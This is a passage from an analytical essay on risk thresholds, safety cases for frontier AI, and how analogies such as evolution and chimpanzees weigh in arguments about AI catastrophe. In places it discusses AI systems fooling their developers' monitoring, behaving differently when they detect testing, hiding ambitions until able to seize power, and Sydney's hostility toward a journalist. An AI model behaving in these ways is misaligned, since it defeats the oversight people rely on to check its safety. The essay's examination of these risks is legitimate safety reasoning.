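If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and she should act on the more likely outcome. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 per cent. This would be the case if a catastrophe did 100 units of harm and a delay did 1, because letting the catastrophe happen would be 99 units worse than delaying.

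This assumes that the delay would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If it had only a one in ten chance of working, it would save 10 units on average when the danger is real and still cost 1, so the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. People who invoke the stakes often argue as though any precaution would be certain to work.

A low threshold can require a lot of evidence for release. Suppose the official starts with a 50 per cent probability of danger and reads several independent reassuring analogies, each as strong as the retriever memo, with a ratio of 3 against danger. If the two mistakes were equally bad, one analogy would be enough to allow the release, because it would lower the probability to 25 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, she should still delay after four analogies, which would lower it to 1.2 per cent. A fifth would lower it to 0.4 per cent, and she could allow the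 release.

She counts each reassuring analogy at its full ratio of 3, and she counts no alarming analogy for more than its ratio. She requires a stronger overall case for release, but she doesn't discount any part of that case.

The stakes also don't make the harm more likely. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one, and it would be a mistake to expect one because the house was expensive. Suppose the official thinks the probability of harm is 0.2 per cent, but reports 2 per cent because the consequences would be terrible. Her superior, whose threshold is 1 per cent, will then delay a release that he should allow at the true estimate of 0.2 per cent. The official has counted the stakes in the probability, and her superior has counted them again in the threshold.

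### Which precaution?

The threshold also depends on what someone proposes to do. Price sets a low bar for "taking a risk seriously", which could mean reading about it or stopping an industry. Stopping an industry is far more disruptive, so the same probability can justify reading about the risk without justifying a shutdown.

I made up the three precaution costs in the table below, expressed as shares of what the catastrophe would cost, and assumed that each precaution would work. The last two columns use the sceptics' and the worried experts' median estimates at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

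| Precaution | Cost, as a share of the catastrophe's | Worth taking above | Sceptics, at 0.12% | Worried experts, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 0.01% | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| A year's delay | 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| A worldwide ban for decades | 30% | 30% | No | No |

On these figures the sceptics should support testing even if the tests would catch only one danger in ten, which would raise the threshold to 0.1 per cent. The worried experts should reject the ban, even though they think a catastrophe is more than a hundred times as likely as the sceptics do. Other figures would give other answers. For example, the worried experts should want the ban if it cost only a tenth of what the catastrophe would. But the two groups would then be arguing about what a ban would cost and whether it would work, and analogies with chimpanzees are of little help with either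 question.

Price suggests a much lower threshold. He estimates that about one in every 10 million commercial flights has a serious accident, and treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could destroy our species. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is 12,000 times that limit.

The flying example supports insisting on low risks, but it doesn't support the specific figure of one in 10 million. Airlines reached their accident rate after decades of crashes and investigations, at a price that passengers were willing to pay. As a threshold for delaying AI by a year, one in 10 million would be right only if a false reassurance were about 10 million times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cares about all the people who might ever live may well think so, but someone who counts mainly the people alive now may not, and Price doesn't argue the point.

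### Where a mistake would cost most

The stakes are also a reason to scrutinize some arguments more than others. The extra scrutiny warranted depends on how much an argument has changed the views of the person who accepts it.

In the one-year delay example, delaying loses 1 unit and a catastrophe loses 100. Suppose the official would put the danger at 50 per cent, but one reassuring argument that she finds very strong has brought her estimate down to 0.5 per cent, so she allows the release. If the argument is worthless, she is running a 50 per cent risk of losing 100 units when a delay would have lost only 1, so her mistake loses 49 units on average.

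Now suppose she would put the danger at 0.5 per cent without one very strong alarming argument, which raises her estimate to 50 per cent, so she delays. If that argument is worthless, she has lost 1 unit to avoid an average loss of half a unit, which leaves her half a unit worse off on average. If the two arguments are equally likely to be flawed and equally easy to check, an hour spent checking the reassuring one is about a hundred times as valuable.

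This holds only for arguments that change her estimate a lot. Suppose a reassuring analogy with a ratio of 3 lowers her estimate from 1.5 per cent to 0.5, and an alarming one of the same strength would raise it from 0.5 to 1.5. Both move her estimate across the threshold, and she loses roughly half a unit if she is wrong about either, so she should check them equally carefully. The enormous harm of a catastrophe is not, by itself, a reason to spend a day on the retriever memo and twenty minutes on the chimpanzee one.

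People who expect catastrophe could therefore reasonably ask for an intensive check of any argument presented as settling the question in favour of safety. They have less justification for checking every casual comparison with dogs or children as intensively. If the official does search one side more thoroughly, she will find more flaws there, for the reasons Kelly gave, and she has to allow for that when she compares the two sides.

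### Whether stakes bear on belief

Some philosophers accept pragmatic encroachment, the view that stakes can affect whether a belief is justified as well as what we should do. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued for it in 2002 with the example of a traveller who hears from a stranger that a train stops at Foxboro. If she asked out of idle curiosity, the stranger's word is enough to justify believing it. If her career depends on getting to Foxboro, the same evidence isn't enough, and she ought to find out more. Jason Stanley defended a similar view of knowledge in 2005.

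They reason roughly that if you are justified in believing something, you should be able to act as though it were true. The traveller whose career is at stake shouldn't just board the train and hope, so she isn't justified in believing that it stops there.

Jessica Brown, a critic of pragmatic encroachment, imagines a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. The surgeon still checks the notes before she operates. An observer might say that she knows which kidney it is, but should look again because removing the wrong one would be so dreadful. If that is right, high stakes can oblige people to check things they already know. Critics also point out that pragmatic encroachment makes knowledge oddly unstable. The traveller could lose her knowledge of the timetable when she gets a phone call about her job, and get it back when she hears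 that the meeting is off.

Brian Weatherson took a position in between in 2005. He agreed that practical interests matter, but thought they affect whether a given degree of confidence amounts to a belief, not whether the confidence is justified. Being 95 per cent sure of something may count as believing it when little depends on it, but not when a great deal does.

I find Brown's explanation the most natural, but the dispute matters less for AI analogies than it might seem. Nobody in it thinks a train is less likely to stop at Foxboro because someone badly needs to go there. Fantl and McGrath could say that an official who is 95 per cent sure an AI system is safe isn't justified in believing it, while Brown could say she may be justified but has to check. They would agree that her confidence should be 95 per cent, and that the retriever memo has the same likelihood ratio however bad a mistake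 would be.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

High stakes don't make a harm more probable, but they can be a reason to recalculate its probability more carefully, and the new estimate may be higher. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how this happens with very low estimates.

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure takes for granted that the reasoning in the report is right. Its authors may have used a false theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in the arithmetic. So the probability of the catastrophe has two parts:

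P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

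Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a careful scientific argument is flawed. They cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

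Even physicists assessing safety have missed things. The New York collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a tiny risk, but until then nobody knew that the flaw made little difference.

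An extremely small probability estimate therefore tells us little unless the chance of a mistake in the argument for it is almost as small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Mangano, one of the physicists who studied the Large Hadron Collider, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Any human argument is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. The reason for calm is that several arguments would all have to fail, and the number adds nothing to that.

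The correction matters only for some decisions. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the official can ignore a risk of one in a billion or one in a million. With Price's threshold of one in 10 million, only the one-in-a-billion risk is acceptable.

The same arithmetic applies to reassuring analogies. If AI is just another tool, the danger is practically nil, because people have used countless tools that never caused a catastrophe. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI differs from other tools in a way that matters, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.5 per cent, and a million more examples of safe tools wouldn't reduce it. To lower it, an optimist has to show either that the difference is unlikely to matter or that AI would be safe even if it does.

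The same correction applies to pessimists' arguments. Ord and his colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that catastrophe is 99 per cent likely, but there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability is 30 per cent. His overall estimate should be about 92 per cent. The correction is sound, but a critic who applies it only to reassuring arguments is making an isolated demand for rigor.

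A second, independent argument helps a great deal. Suppose two such arguments each put the risk at one in a billion, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case were one in a thousand, the total risk would be about two in a billion, close to the original estimate. Ord and his colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to argue as hard as it can that the danger is real.

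### What false alarms cost

So far C has been just a number, but real false alarms have victims. If a delayed AI system would have helped find a treatment for a disease, people will die who might have lived. They are harder to picture than the victims of a catastrophe because nobody will ever know who they were.

Raising the alarm also has costs. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the risk of AI taking over is high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 per cent, and that people should try everything that would help a bit, including ways to slow AI development at dangerous moments. He therefore objects to the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he takes to be that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone and only a global halt can prevent it.

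He worries that people who believe this will neglect easier measures. They may also accept bad bargains to avoid extinction, such as putting AI development under such centralised control that a small group of humans could seize power. Or they may give up, reasoning that the world will never agree to a ban lasting decades, so working on the problem is pointless. He says that gloomy messages about climate change already lead some people to give up. He also recalls trying to persuade someone to start funding AI safety who took the danger very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on it. He failed because this person thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and considered that a dumb idea.

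Overstated alarm could do harm even when the danger is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent probability and would do 100 units of harm. Modest measures would cut the probability to 6 per cent, preventing 4 units of harm on average. A ban would cut it to 1 per cent, preventing 9 units, but a campaign for a ban has only a 2 per cent chance of success, so the campaign would prevent 0.18 units on average. If overstated alarm shifts most of the support from the modest measures to the campaign, people will be less safe.

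MacAskill says he is fairly unsure whether the book is harmful on balance, and different estimates could easily reverse the conclusion. People who think the modest measures would barely work should prefer pursuing a ban, even if it is unlikely to succeed. But his objection shows that "better safe than sorry" does not justify exaggerating a danger, because an exaggerated estimate can lead people to choose the wrong precaution, as can one that is too low.

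A false alarm may also raise the risk of catastrophe. Barnett's reader admitted that needless delay would slightly increase the risk of extinction. Suppose the one-year delay adds 2 percentage points to the chance of another, equally bad catastrophe, perhaps because a more reckless country gets ahead. The cost of the delay then rises from 1 unit to 3, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

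### If the stakes are unlimited

As L grows, C / (C + L) approaches zero. If human extinction is infinitely bad, it seems that even a tiny chance of it would justify any precaution, and no reassuring argument could ever be good enough. People who write about existential risk call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money from someone by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary.

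Price takes the objection seriously, but says that it doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He adds that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. His reply answers someone who accepts those probabilities, but it won't persuade LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero. It also gives no guidance on the next alarming claim, which may come from people with fewer credentials.

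A better reply may be that precautions can add risks of their own. Suppose a precaution has a fixed cost and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of another, equally bad catastrophe. As the catastrophes get worse, the fixed cost matters less, but the added risk doesn't shrink, so the threshold for taking the precaution falls towards 2 per cent but never below it. When the stakes are huge, pessimists and optimists therefore both have to establish whether a precaution reduces the total risk of catastrophe.

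Ord and his colleagues make a similar reply to the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. We can't completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for that to happen. It seems just as likely that failing to drop it will destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

The small chances that a precaution would prevent or cause a disaster don't cancel out for AI, because people have described particular ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But anyone who uses a very small probability to justify a very costly precaution should have to explain why the precaution is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. For a worldwide ban, that would include explaining how governments would enforce it and what might happen if one refused.

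### Safety cases

Engineers use safety cases to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to do something dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The paper proposes that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, should produce them too, either voluntarily or because regulators require it.

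A company can test a system, find nothing alarming and release it. To make a safety case, it also has to explain why those results are good evidence that the system is safe. The tests might have been too easy, or the system might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

A company might argue that its new model is safe to release because last year's model was safe and the two are very similar. This is an argument by analogy, with last year's model as the source. Suppose a reviewer notices that the new model can work unsupervised for days, whereas the old one could do so for only an hour. In an ordinary debate, the reviewer might have to show that this difference is critical, but in a safety case the company has to show that it isn't. The reviewer has good reason to hold the reassuring analogy to a stricter standard, because the company has chosen to expose other people to the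 risk.

A fair reviewer would still acknowledge that the analogy to last year's safe release is some evidence about this year's, and would ask for a second argument that covers the longer tasks. Suppose the company offers one, based on software that shuts the model down if it does anything forbidden. If each argument has one chance in a hundred of failing, and they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if there is also one chance in a thousand of a problem that would make both fail, such as the model learning to fool the company's monitoring, then the chance that both fail is about 11 in 10,000. The reviewer should spend most of their time looking for that kind of shared problem.

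The words "safe enough in a given operational context" also allow the standard to vary with the harm at stake. A model that suggests recipes needs a much weaker case than one that runs a company's computer network. If the regulator fixes the standard in advance, the company and its critics can agree on how much evidence the company must provide without first settling whether AI will doom humanity. They still have to agree on what counts as safe enough, and most of their disagreement about the consequences of being wrong will probably arise there.

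A safety case has an obvious weakness because the company that writes it wants to conclude that its system is safe. Ord and his colleagues warn that people who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to reach that answer, whether they are protesters who want to find danger or advocates who want to find safety. This is a good reason to have outsiders challenge the case, which is probably more useful than asking the company to try harder to be objective.

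Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. In 2024, Buhl and her colleagues discussed what had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate about them as nascent.

Lawmakers could make safety cases compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what AI systems can do, and that it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. Such rules wouldn't necessarily require safety cases, but if they did, companies would no longer be the only judges of whether their systems were safe enough.

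Whoever wants to run an AI system has the burden of making the safety case for it, whatever they think about AI risk. Suppose a company's founders are very afraid of AI, and argue that they should build a powerful system because someone less careful will otherwise do it first. They may be right, but their fear doesn't make the system safer. They need to make the same safety case as a company that thinks the worry is silly, and a reviewer who shares their fears should check it just as carefully.

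## Analogies that carry a conclusion alone

Suppose two companies each argue that their new AI model is safe because it resembles last year's, which did no harm. One company offers no other evidence, while the other also has test results, a monitoring system and a study of the model's inner workings. The two comparisons are equally good, but a reviewer with time to check only one should check the first company's, because that company has no case left if the comparison fails.

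The fourth ground for unequal scrutiny is an analogy's weight, which is how much support the conclusion would lose without the analogy. An analogy deserves attention in proportion to its weight. Two equally good analogies can differ a lot in weight, and some have none because the speaker isn't using them to argue.

### What people use analogies for

Barnett says an analogy can explain a new concept, evoke a picture, or serve as one example in a reference class. He thinks analogies of the first two kinds are generally bad arguments, though they may be useful in other ways. He considers an example from a reference class an argument, but a weak one until somebody has looked for the rest of the class.

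Only an analogy used as a reference class supports a conclusion. One of Barnett's commenters opened a physics textbook at random and found electromagnetic fields compared to shaking strings. That comparison helps students understand the theory but gives them no reason to believe it. The same commenter mentioned someone who had compared language models to mattresses, and said he would be very annoyed by a critic who objected that you can't sleep on a language model.

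An analogy meant only to illustrate can still change what people believe. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had flatly called an AI "an unseen actress" who is playing a character for now, whereas Russell had said only that building advanced AI was "sort of like" meeting aliens. The actress comparison could convince someone that a hidden personality lies behind a chatbot's polite answers without giving them any new evidence for it. So it is fair to ask whether an illustrative analogy misleads, but not to demand that it prove something, because that isn't its purpose.

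A third commenter put analogies and reference classes on one scale, according to how easily an opponent can respond with a rival comparison. The chimpanzee is near the analogy end, since anyone can respond with a comparison to a retriever. An insurer's record of house fires is near the reference-class end, because few people would dispute which houses belong in it.

### The removal test

The simplest way to judge how much a conclusion depends on an analogy is to ask how confident you would be in the conclusion if nobody had thought of the analogy.

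Suppose the official starts at even odds on whether an AI system is dangerous. She has five independent considerations that point to danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and one of them is an analogy. Together they raise her odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Without the analogy, her odds would be 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A colleague who also starts at even odds but has only the analogy reaches 67 per cent, and would be at 50 per cent without it.

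The analogy doubles the odds for both of them, so he has no reason to discount it for standing alone, but he does have good reason to examine it more closely. If it proved worthless, his confidence would fall by 17 points and hers by 3, so an hour spent looking for a flaw is worth nearly six times as much to him. He would also be right to ask for more support before becoming very confident. To be 97 per cent sure from a single analogy, he would need one that multiplied the odds by about 32.

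Percentage points are misleading near 0 and 100, though. When the official drops from 97 per cent to 94, her chance of being wrong doubles. Suppose instead that all five considerations are reassuring, and she will allow a release only if the danger is below 5 per cent. With all five she puts the danger at 3 per cent and allows the release. Without the analogy she puts it at 6 per cent and delays. Her colleague, relying on one reassuring analogy, puts the danger at 33 per cent and would delay with or without it. She has more reason than he does to check the analogy before acting, even though it changed her estimate less.

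The test can also make every consideration look dispensable. If the official loses her five considerations one by one, her confidence falls from 97 per cent to 94, 89, 80, 67 and then 50. She could truthfully say of any one of them that her case doesn't rest on it. But a critic who already rejects four of them is in the colleague's position, and has good reason to concentrate on the fifth. Anyone who answers criticism of an analogy by saying the case doesn't depend on it should be ready to say what the case does depend on.

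### Several supports that are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the considerations are independent, meaning that once you know whether the conclusion is true, learning one consideration gives you no information about the others.

Restating an analogy with new examples doesn't add independent evidence. People evolved a taste for sugar and invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. They evolved a desire for sex and invented contraception. They evolved an appetite for rich food and filled supermarkets with ice cream. All three examples come from natural selection, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence that training for one thing can produce a desire for something else. Anyone who shows that natural selection is a poor guide to AI training has answered all three.

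Suppose three of the official's five considerations are of this kind, and that together they deserve a single ratio of 2. Three examples are slightly stronger evidence than one, because they make a fluke less likely. Her odds are then 8 to 1, and giving up the evolution analogy lowers her probability by three times as many percentage points as she would have guessed.

| What the conclusion rests on | Confidence with the analogy | Confidence without it |
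|---|---|---|
| Five independent considerations | 97% | 94% |
| Five considerations, three of them restating one analogy | 89% | 80% |
| One analogy | 67% | 50% |

A critic can spot such repetition by asking whether one objection would defeat several of the supports. The objection that evolution had no engineers watching it applies equally to the sweetener, contraceptive and ice cream examples, but not to evidence from the behaviour of AI systems, which may have other faults.

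### Evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 people argued at length about how much Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on the evolution analogy. MacAskill, who also thought the book's message might do harm, thinks the analogy gives a layperson the gist of AI training and shows that you don't automatically get what you trained for once conditions change. But he thinks it gives a bad sense of how difficult alignment is. He takes the book to argue that evolution could not have foreseen sucralose or birth control, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will have goals just as unpredictable and just as far from what its makers wanted.

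His most basic objection is the usual one, that AI developers, unlike evolution, will be planning for unfamiliar environments. He also lists things that developers can do and evolution couldn't:

- They can watch how an AI behaves in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it go wrong.
- They can shape an individual mind throughout its training, where evolution could only pick among random variations in genomes.
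- They can use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what is happening inside a system.
- They can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded heavily.

Jeremy Gillen agreed that these differences are real, but thought MacAskill was using them against an argument the book doesn't make. On Gillen's reading, evolution supports only the modest premise that training affects preferences in complicated ways nobody understands well. The book also supports this premise with odd behaviour in AI systems. It follows only that alignment isn't trivial and fools shouldn't attempt it. The book reaches its alarming conclusion through other premises, as the table shows.

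| Premise, on Gillen's reading | MacAskill's points that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Training affects preferences in complicated, poorly understood ways | None directly |
| Some of these complications are hard to spot | Wide testing, interpretability |
| Some are hard to fix | Shaping individual minds, training against power-seeking |
| Some appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, reflected on itself or built new AIs | None |

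Gillen quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the complications were all visible early and easy to solve, their warning would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Their actual title says "anyone" instead of "any fool", so they must be relying on something besides the evolution analogy. He thinks MacAskill's summary removed the premises that make the argument work and then faulted the analogy for not supporting the conclusion without them.

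### Was Gillen asking too much?

Gillen also argued that MacAskill's points were about the whole process of developing an AI, whereas the book's analogy was about a single training run. A commenter asked which of the points couldn't apply to a single run, and said the book was nowhere near that precise. The commenter thought the imprecision was acceptable in a popular book, but called Gillen's complaint "somewhat of an isolated demand for rigor".

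Gillen explained that by "a single run" he meant an automatic process working through a set of training data, with no human checking the results and making adjustments. The commenter doubted that many readers would take the book that way. If Yudkowsky and Soares did mean that, the commenter thought, they needed to explain how their argument applied to the way companies actually train AI, and the commenter couldn't remember them doing so. Gillen couldn't either, though he didn't think a general audience needed the explanation.

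By Alexander's test, the commenter was right on this point. Gillen had held MacAskill's short review to a distinction that the book doesn't clearly draw, and he conceded that with enough hostile nitpicking he could make the book look as bad as he had made the review look.

His complaint about the missing premises is different. A summary that leaves out premises an author states is inaccurate, and objecting to that doesn't require an unusual standard of precision. The best defence of MacAskill, also raised in the thread, is that books like this offer rough arguments, not proofs. A reader who finds the supplementary premises unconvincing may reasonably say that the book argues mainly from evolution and fails to establish its conclusion. That verdict seems right, but a critic who reaches it should still mention the premises and say why they fail, so that people who haven't read the book can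 check.

### What the book's text supports

Suppose Gillen is right about the structure, and the strong conclusion holds only if all the premises do. The official is 90 per cent sure that training affects preferences in complicated ways, and would be 80 per cent sure without the evolution analogy. She thinks that if this premise is true, there is an even chance that the remaining premises are true as well. She is therefore 45 per cent sure of the conclusion, and would be 40 per cent sure without the analogy. Even a proof of the premise about training would raise her confidence only to 50 per cent.

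So the analogy would matter little to the argument, and MacAskill's objections to it would barely weaken the case. But the other premises would have to show that disaster is nearly certain, and Gillen admits that the chapter supports them unevenly. The chapter gives a few examples of complications that are hard to spot, but no support for the claim that they are hard to fix.

Gillen may also be giving the evolution analogy too little weight. Someone observing our ancestors would have seen the desire for sex lead regularly to children, with no hint of contraception. Another participant made a related point in favour of the analogy, and argued that humans moved from surroundings with few options into a civilisation with a great many, and that an AI that became able to seize power would go through a similar change. Nobody could test beforehand how the AI would behave after that change, just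 as telling a man that he is emperor of the galaxy would not show how he would behave if he really were. If that is a fair use of evolution, the analogy also supports the premise that some complications stay hidden, and MacAskill's point about testing applies to it directly.

Reviewers of the book disagreed about its dependence on the analogy with evolution. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says it "leans heavily" on the comparison when it argues that a superintelligence would want to disempower humanity. He adds that, unlike evolution, AI training is done by engineers whose companies have to sell useful products and obey the law, a difference MacAskill didn't list.

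*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a colleague of the book's authors, denies that the book's main case rests on the evolution analogy alone. It points out that the book discusses how evolution differs from AI engineering and devotes two later chapters to why the companies' plans would fail. The book uses evolution to illustrate one point, that the link between what a mind was trained for and what it wants once it is much smarter is complex and not fixed in advance.

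In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, Simplicia takes the opposite view. She asks why anyone would declare the whole problem intractable from an armchair, on the basis of an analogy with evolution. Her objection would be decisive if the analogy were Doomimir's only basis for that claim.

The colleague's reply in effect applies the removal test by restating the argument without evolution. Training a mind for success tends to give it many competing drives that happen to balance out as success in training. Today's AI systems show signs of such drives. Developers' fixes seem to hide problems without addressing their causes, so a safeguard that works in English may fail when users switch to Portuguese.

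Two of these three steps concern AI systems themselves, so they do not depend on the analogy to evolution. The first step is less clear. The reply's author thinks it is not hard to see from theory why that step would be true, and that evolution only helped researchers notice it. But if a reader accepts the step mainly because something similar happened to humans, the analogy is still supporting the argument, even though nobody has mentioned it.

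The evidence about AI systems has problems of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became enraged when it failed. Collier observes in *More Was Possible* that Sydney resembled a jealous ex-girlfriend, which isn't a very alien kind of mind. She also wrote in September 2025 that the available techniques had made such open hostility extremely rare, though she agreed that they might not work on more capable systems. Her criticisms don't affect the argument from evolution, nor do MacAskill's affect the evidence from Sydney, as one would expect if the two supports are largely independent.

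The later chapters rely on analogies too. Kraus describes one that compares aligning a superintelligence with safety engineering in three other fields. Faults in a space probe may show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for every weakness. These comparisons support the premises that Gillen said the rest of the argument depends on, that problems will be hard to see and hard to fix.

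The three comparisons are fairly independent of evolution, but the one with space probes assumes a sharp break between AI systems that people can study safely and the first one that could kill everybody. Kraus thinks the authors don't make clear why they expect this break, and suggests they may be thinking of how far human intelligence outran that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger. If so, the argument relies on human evolution after all, to support a different premise. Collier thinks the book's argument depends on AI leaping ahead suddenly, and complains that the idea gets only two sentences in the introduction.

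Yudkowsky has denied that his argument depends on a sudden leap, and the colleague defends him with another analogy. In it, someone says his general can never stage a coup because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but there is still a day when the general becomes able to win, and tests he passed before then may not predict what he does afterwards. This shows well how a gradual process can lead to a sudden danger. But it supports the claim that AI will follow this pattern only to the extent that a superintelligence would resemble a general with reasons to hide his ambitions, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

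The book's text therefore supports Gillen's point that evolution isn't the whole argument. It also supports MacAskill's broader doubt, repeated in his answer to the reply, about how anyone can be so confident that all the available safety work will be insufficient. Removing the evolution analogy would weaken the book's case somewhat, and removing the probes, the reactors and the general as well would leave much less of it. Critics who want to scrutinise these analogies in proportion to their importance to the case should spend at least as long on the general as on evolution, though the general has received far less criticism.

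Collier also describes something close to an unplanned removal test. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. In the book, AI is dangerous partly because developers grow it through training and can't simply write good values in. That reason doesn't apply to handwritten AI, yet he reached the same conclusion both times.

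Collier takes this as a sign that the conclusion doesn't respond to evidence. It could also mean that Yudkowsky has two separate reasons, and she notes that Soares, at least, still held the older one in 2022. But if the older reason was enough to convince them, the newer one has little weight, however prominent it is in the book.

An analogy can matter more to an audience than to the speaker. One commenter who shares the pessimists' worries doubted that the evolution analogy had convinced even the people who use it, and thought that knowing something about how agents work was enough to convince someone. If this is true, refuting the analogy won't change the minds of those who use it. A newcomer who has read only the book may have little besides the analogy to go on, so it is reasonable for her to examine it more closely than Yudkowsky does and to ask him for the argument that persuaded him.

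### Analogies that nobody announces

The removal test works only if people notice the analogy. After criticising other people's comparisons, Barnett wrote that he expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and people to deliberately shape them to fill largely human roles. He expects AIs to be everywhere, helping people and befriending hundreds of millions of them.

A reader replied that this was an analogy with human children, although Barnett never said that AIs were like children. Children who spend plenty of time with other people usually turn out well, so constant contact with AIs sounds reassuring to anyone already thinking of children. The same contact would have sounded sinister if the passage had begun with incomprehensible alien minds that had learned from an internet full of material on manipulating people. The reader thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one,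 which people can recognise and challenge. A hidden analogy may pass for a technical argument, and critics then have to answer it with a long technical explanation.

Barnett replied that he had openly presented the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, so that readers could compare his expectations with those behind the usual analogies, and had not meant it as an argument. He added a paragraph to the post to make this clearer.

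This is a fair answer by his own classification. The passage evokes a picture, his complaint about analogies doesn't depend on that picture, and nobody should count it as evidence that AI will be safe. It would be a poor answer if he or anyone else later cited the picture as a reason for optimism.

Another reader thought "AIs will be alien" was an excellent model, yet agreed with almost every sentence of Barnett's description. The exception was a claim that engineers would directly determine how AIs behave, which the reader called false. If people can accept nearly all the same facts and still think of aliens, then the comfort came from the comparison with children. A third reader remarked that Barnett's AIs could equally well be compared to immigrants who would take people's jobs and change the character of society.

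Pessimists also use analogies without announcing them. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AIs and don't craft them, "grown" suggests a living thing with a nature of its own. They do make one comparison openly, as Kraus explains. Engineers can't work out a model's behaviour from its numbers, just as parents can't work out a baby's from its DNA. The comparison with human children is therefore worrying here, although it is reassuring in the other account.

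The field's technical vocabulary also contains many old comparisons. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that artificial neural networks barely resemble biological ones, and that "reward" and "attention" have different meanings in machine learning than in ordinary speech. Someone who hears that an AI "seeks reward" may imagine it craving something, but "reward" refers to a number that the training process uses to adjust the system. The word isn't evidence for or against training also producing something like a craving.

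Rewriting a claim without the suggestive words is usually the quickest check. An AI researcher in the same discussion said he could explain every comparison he used in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program, but admitted that the comparisons still brought in connotations from human life. Rewritten this way, Barnett's picture is that developers train AIs on human writing, test them and keep the ones that behave well. That is some reason to expect AIs to understand human concepts and to behave well when tested. Whether they would still behave well with much more power needs a separate argument, which the word "born" made it easy to overlook.

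## Telling justified scrutiny from motivated scrutiny

A critic who scrutinises the chimpanzee analogy but not the retriever analogy will rarely admit that she just dislikes the chimpanzee analogy's conclusion. She will say that its defenders claim too much, that catastrophe is improbable, that a false alarm would do great harm, or that their whole case depends on one comparison. If each of these four grounds independently has an even chance of favouring strictness towards a given analogy, the chance that at least one does is 15 in 16, or about 94 per cent. So someone who dislikes an analogy and then looks for a respectable reason to be strict with it will nearly always find one.

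Writers disagree about whether anyone can detect motivated scrutiny. Alexander looks at conduct, comparing what a critic demands of each side, while Myers looks for the difference in the critic's state of mind. Kelly thinks a critic's motive doesn't matter if the flaws she finds are real. Greg Colbourn, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, doubts that people who badly want a claim to be false notice that motive when they argue, and calls it "mostly a hidden bias".

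### A search that could have ended differently

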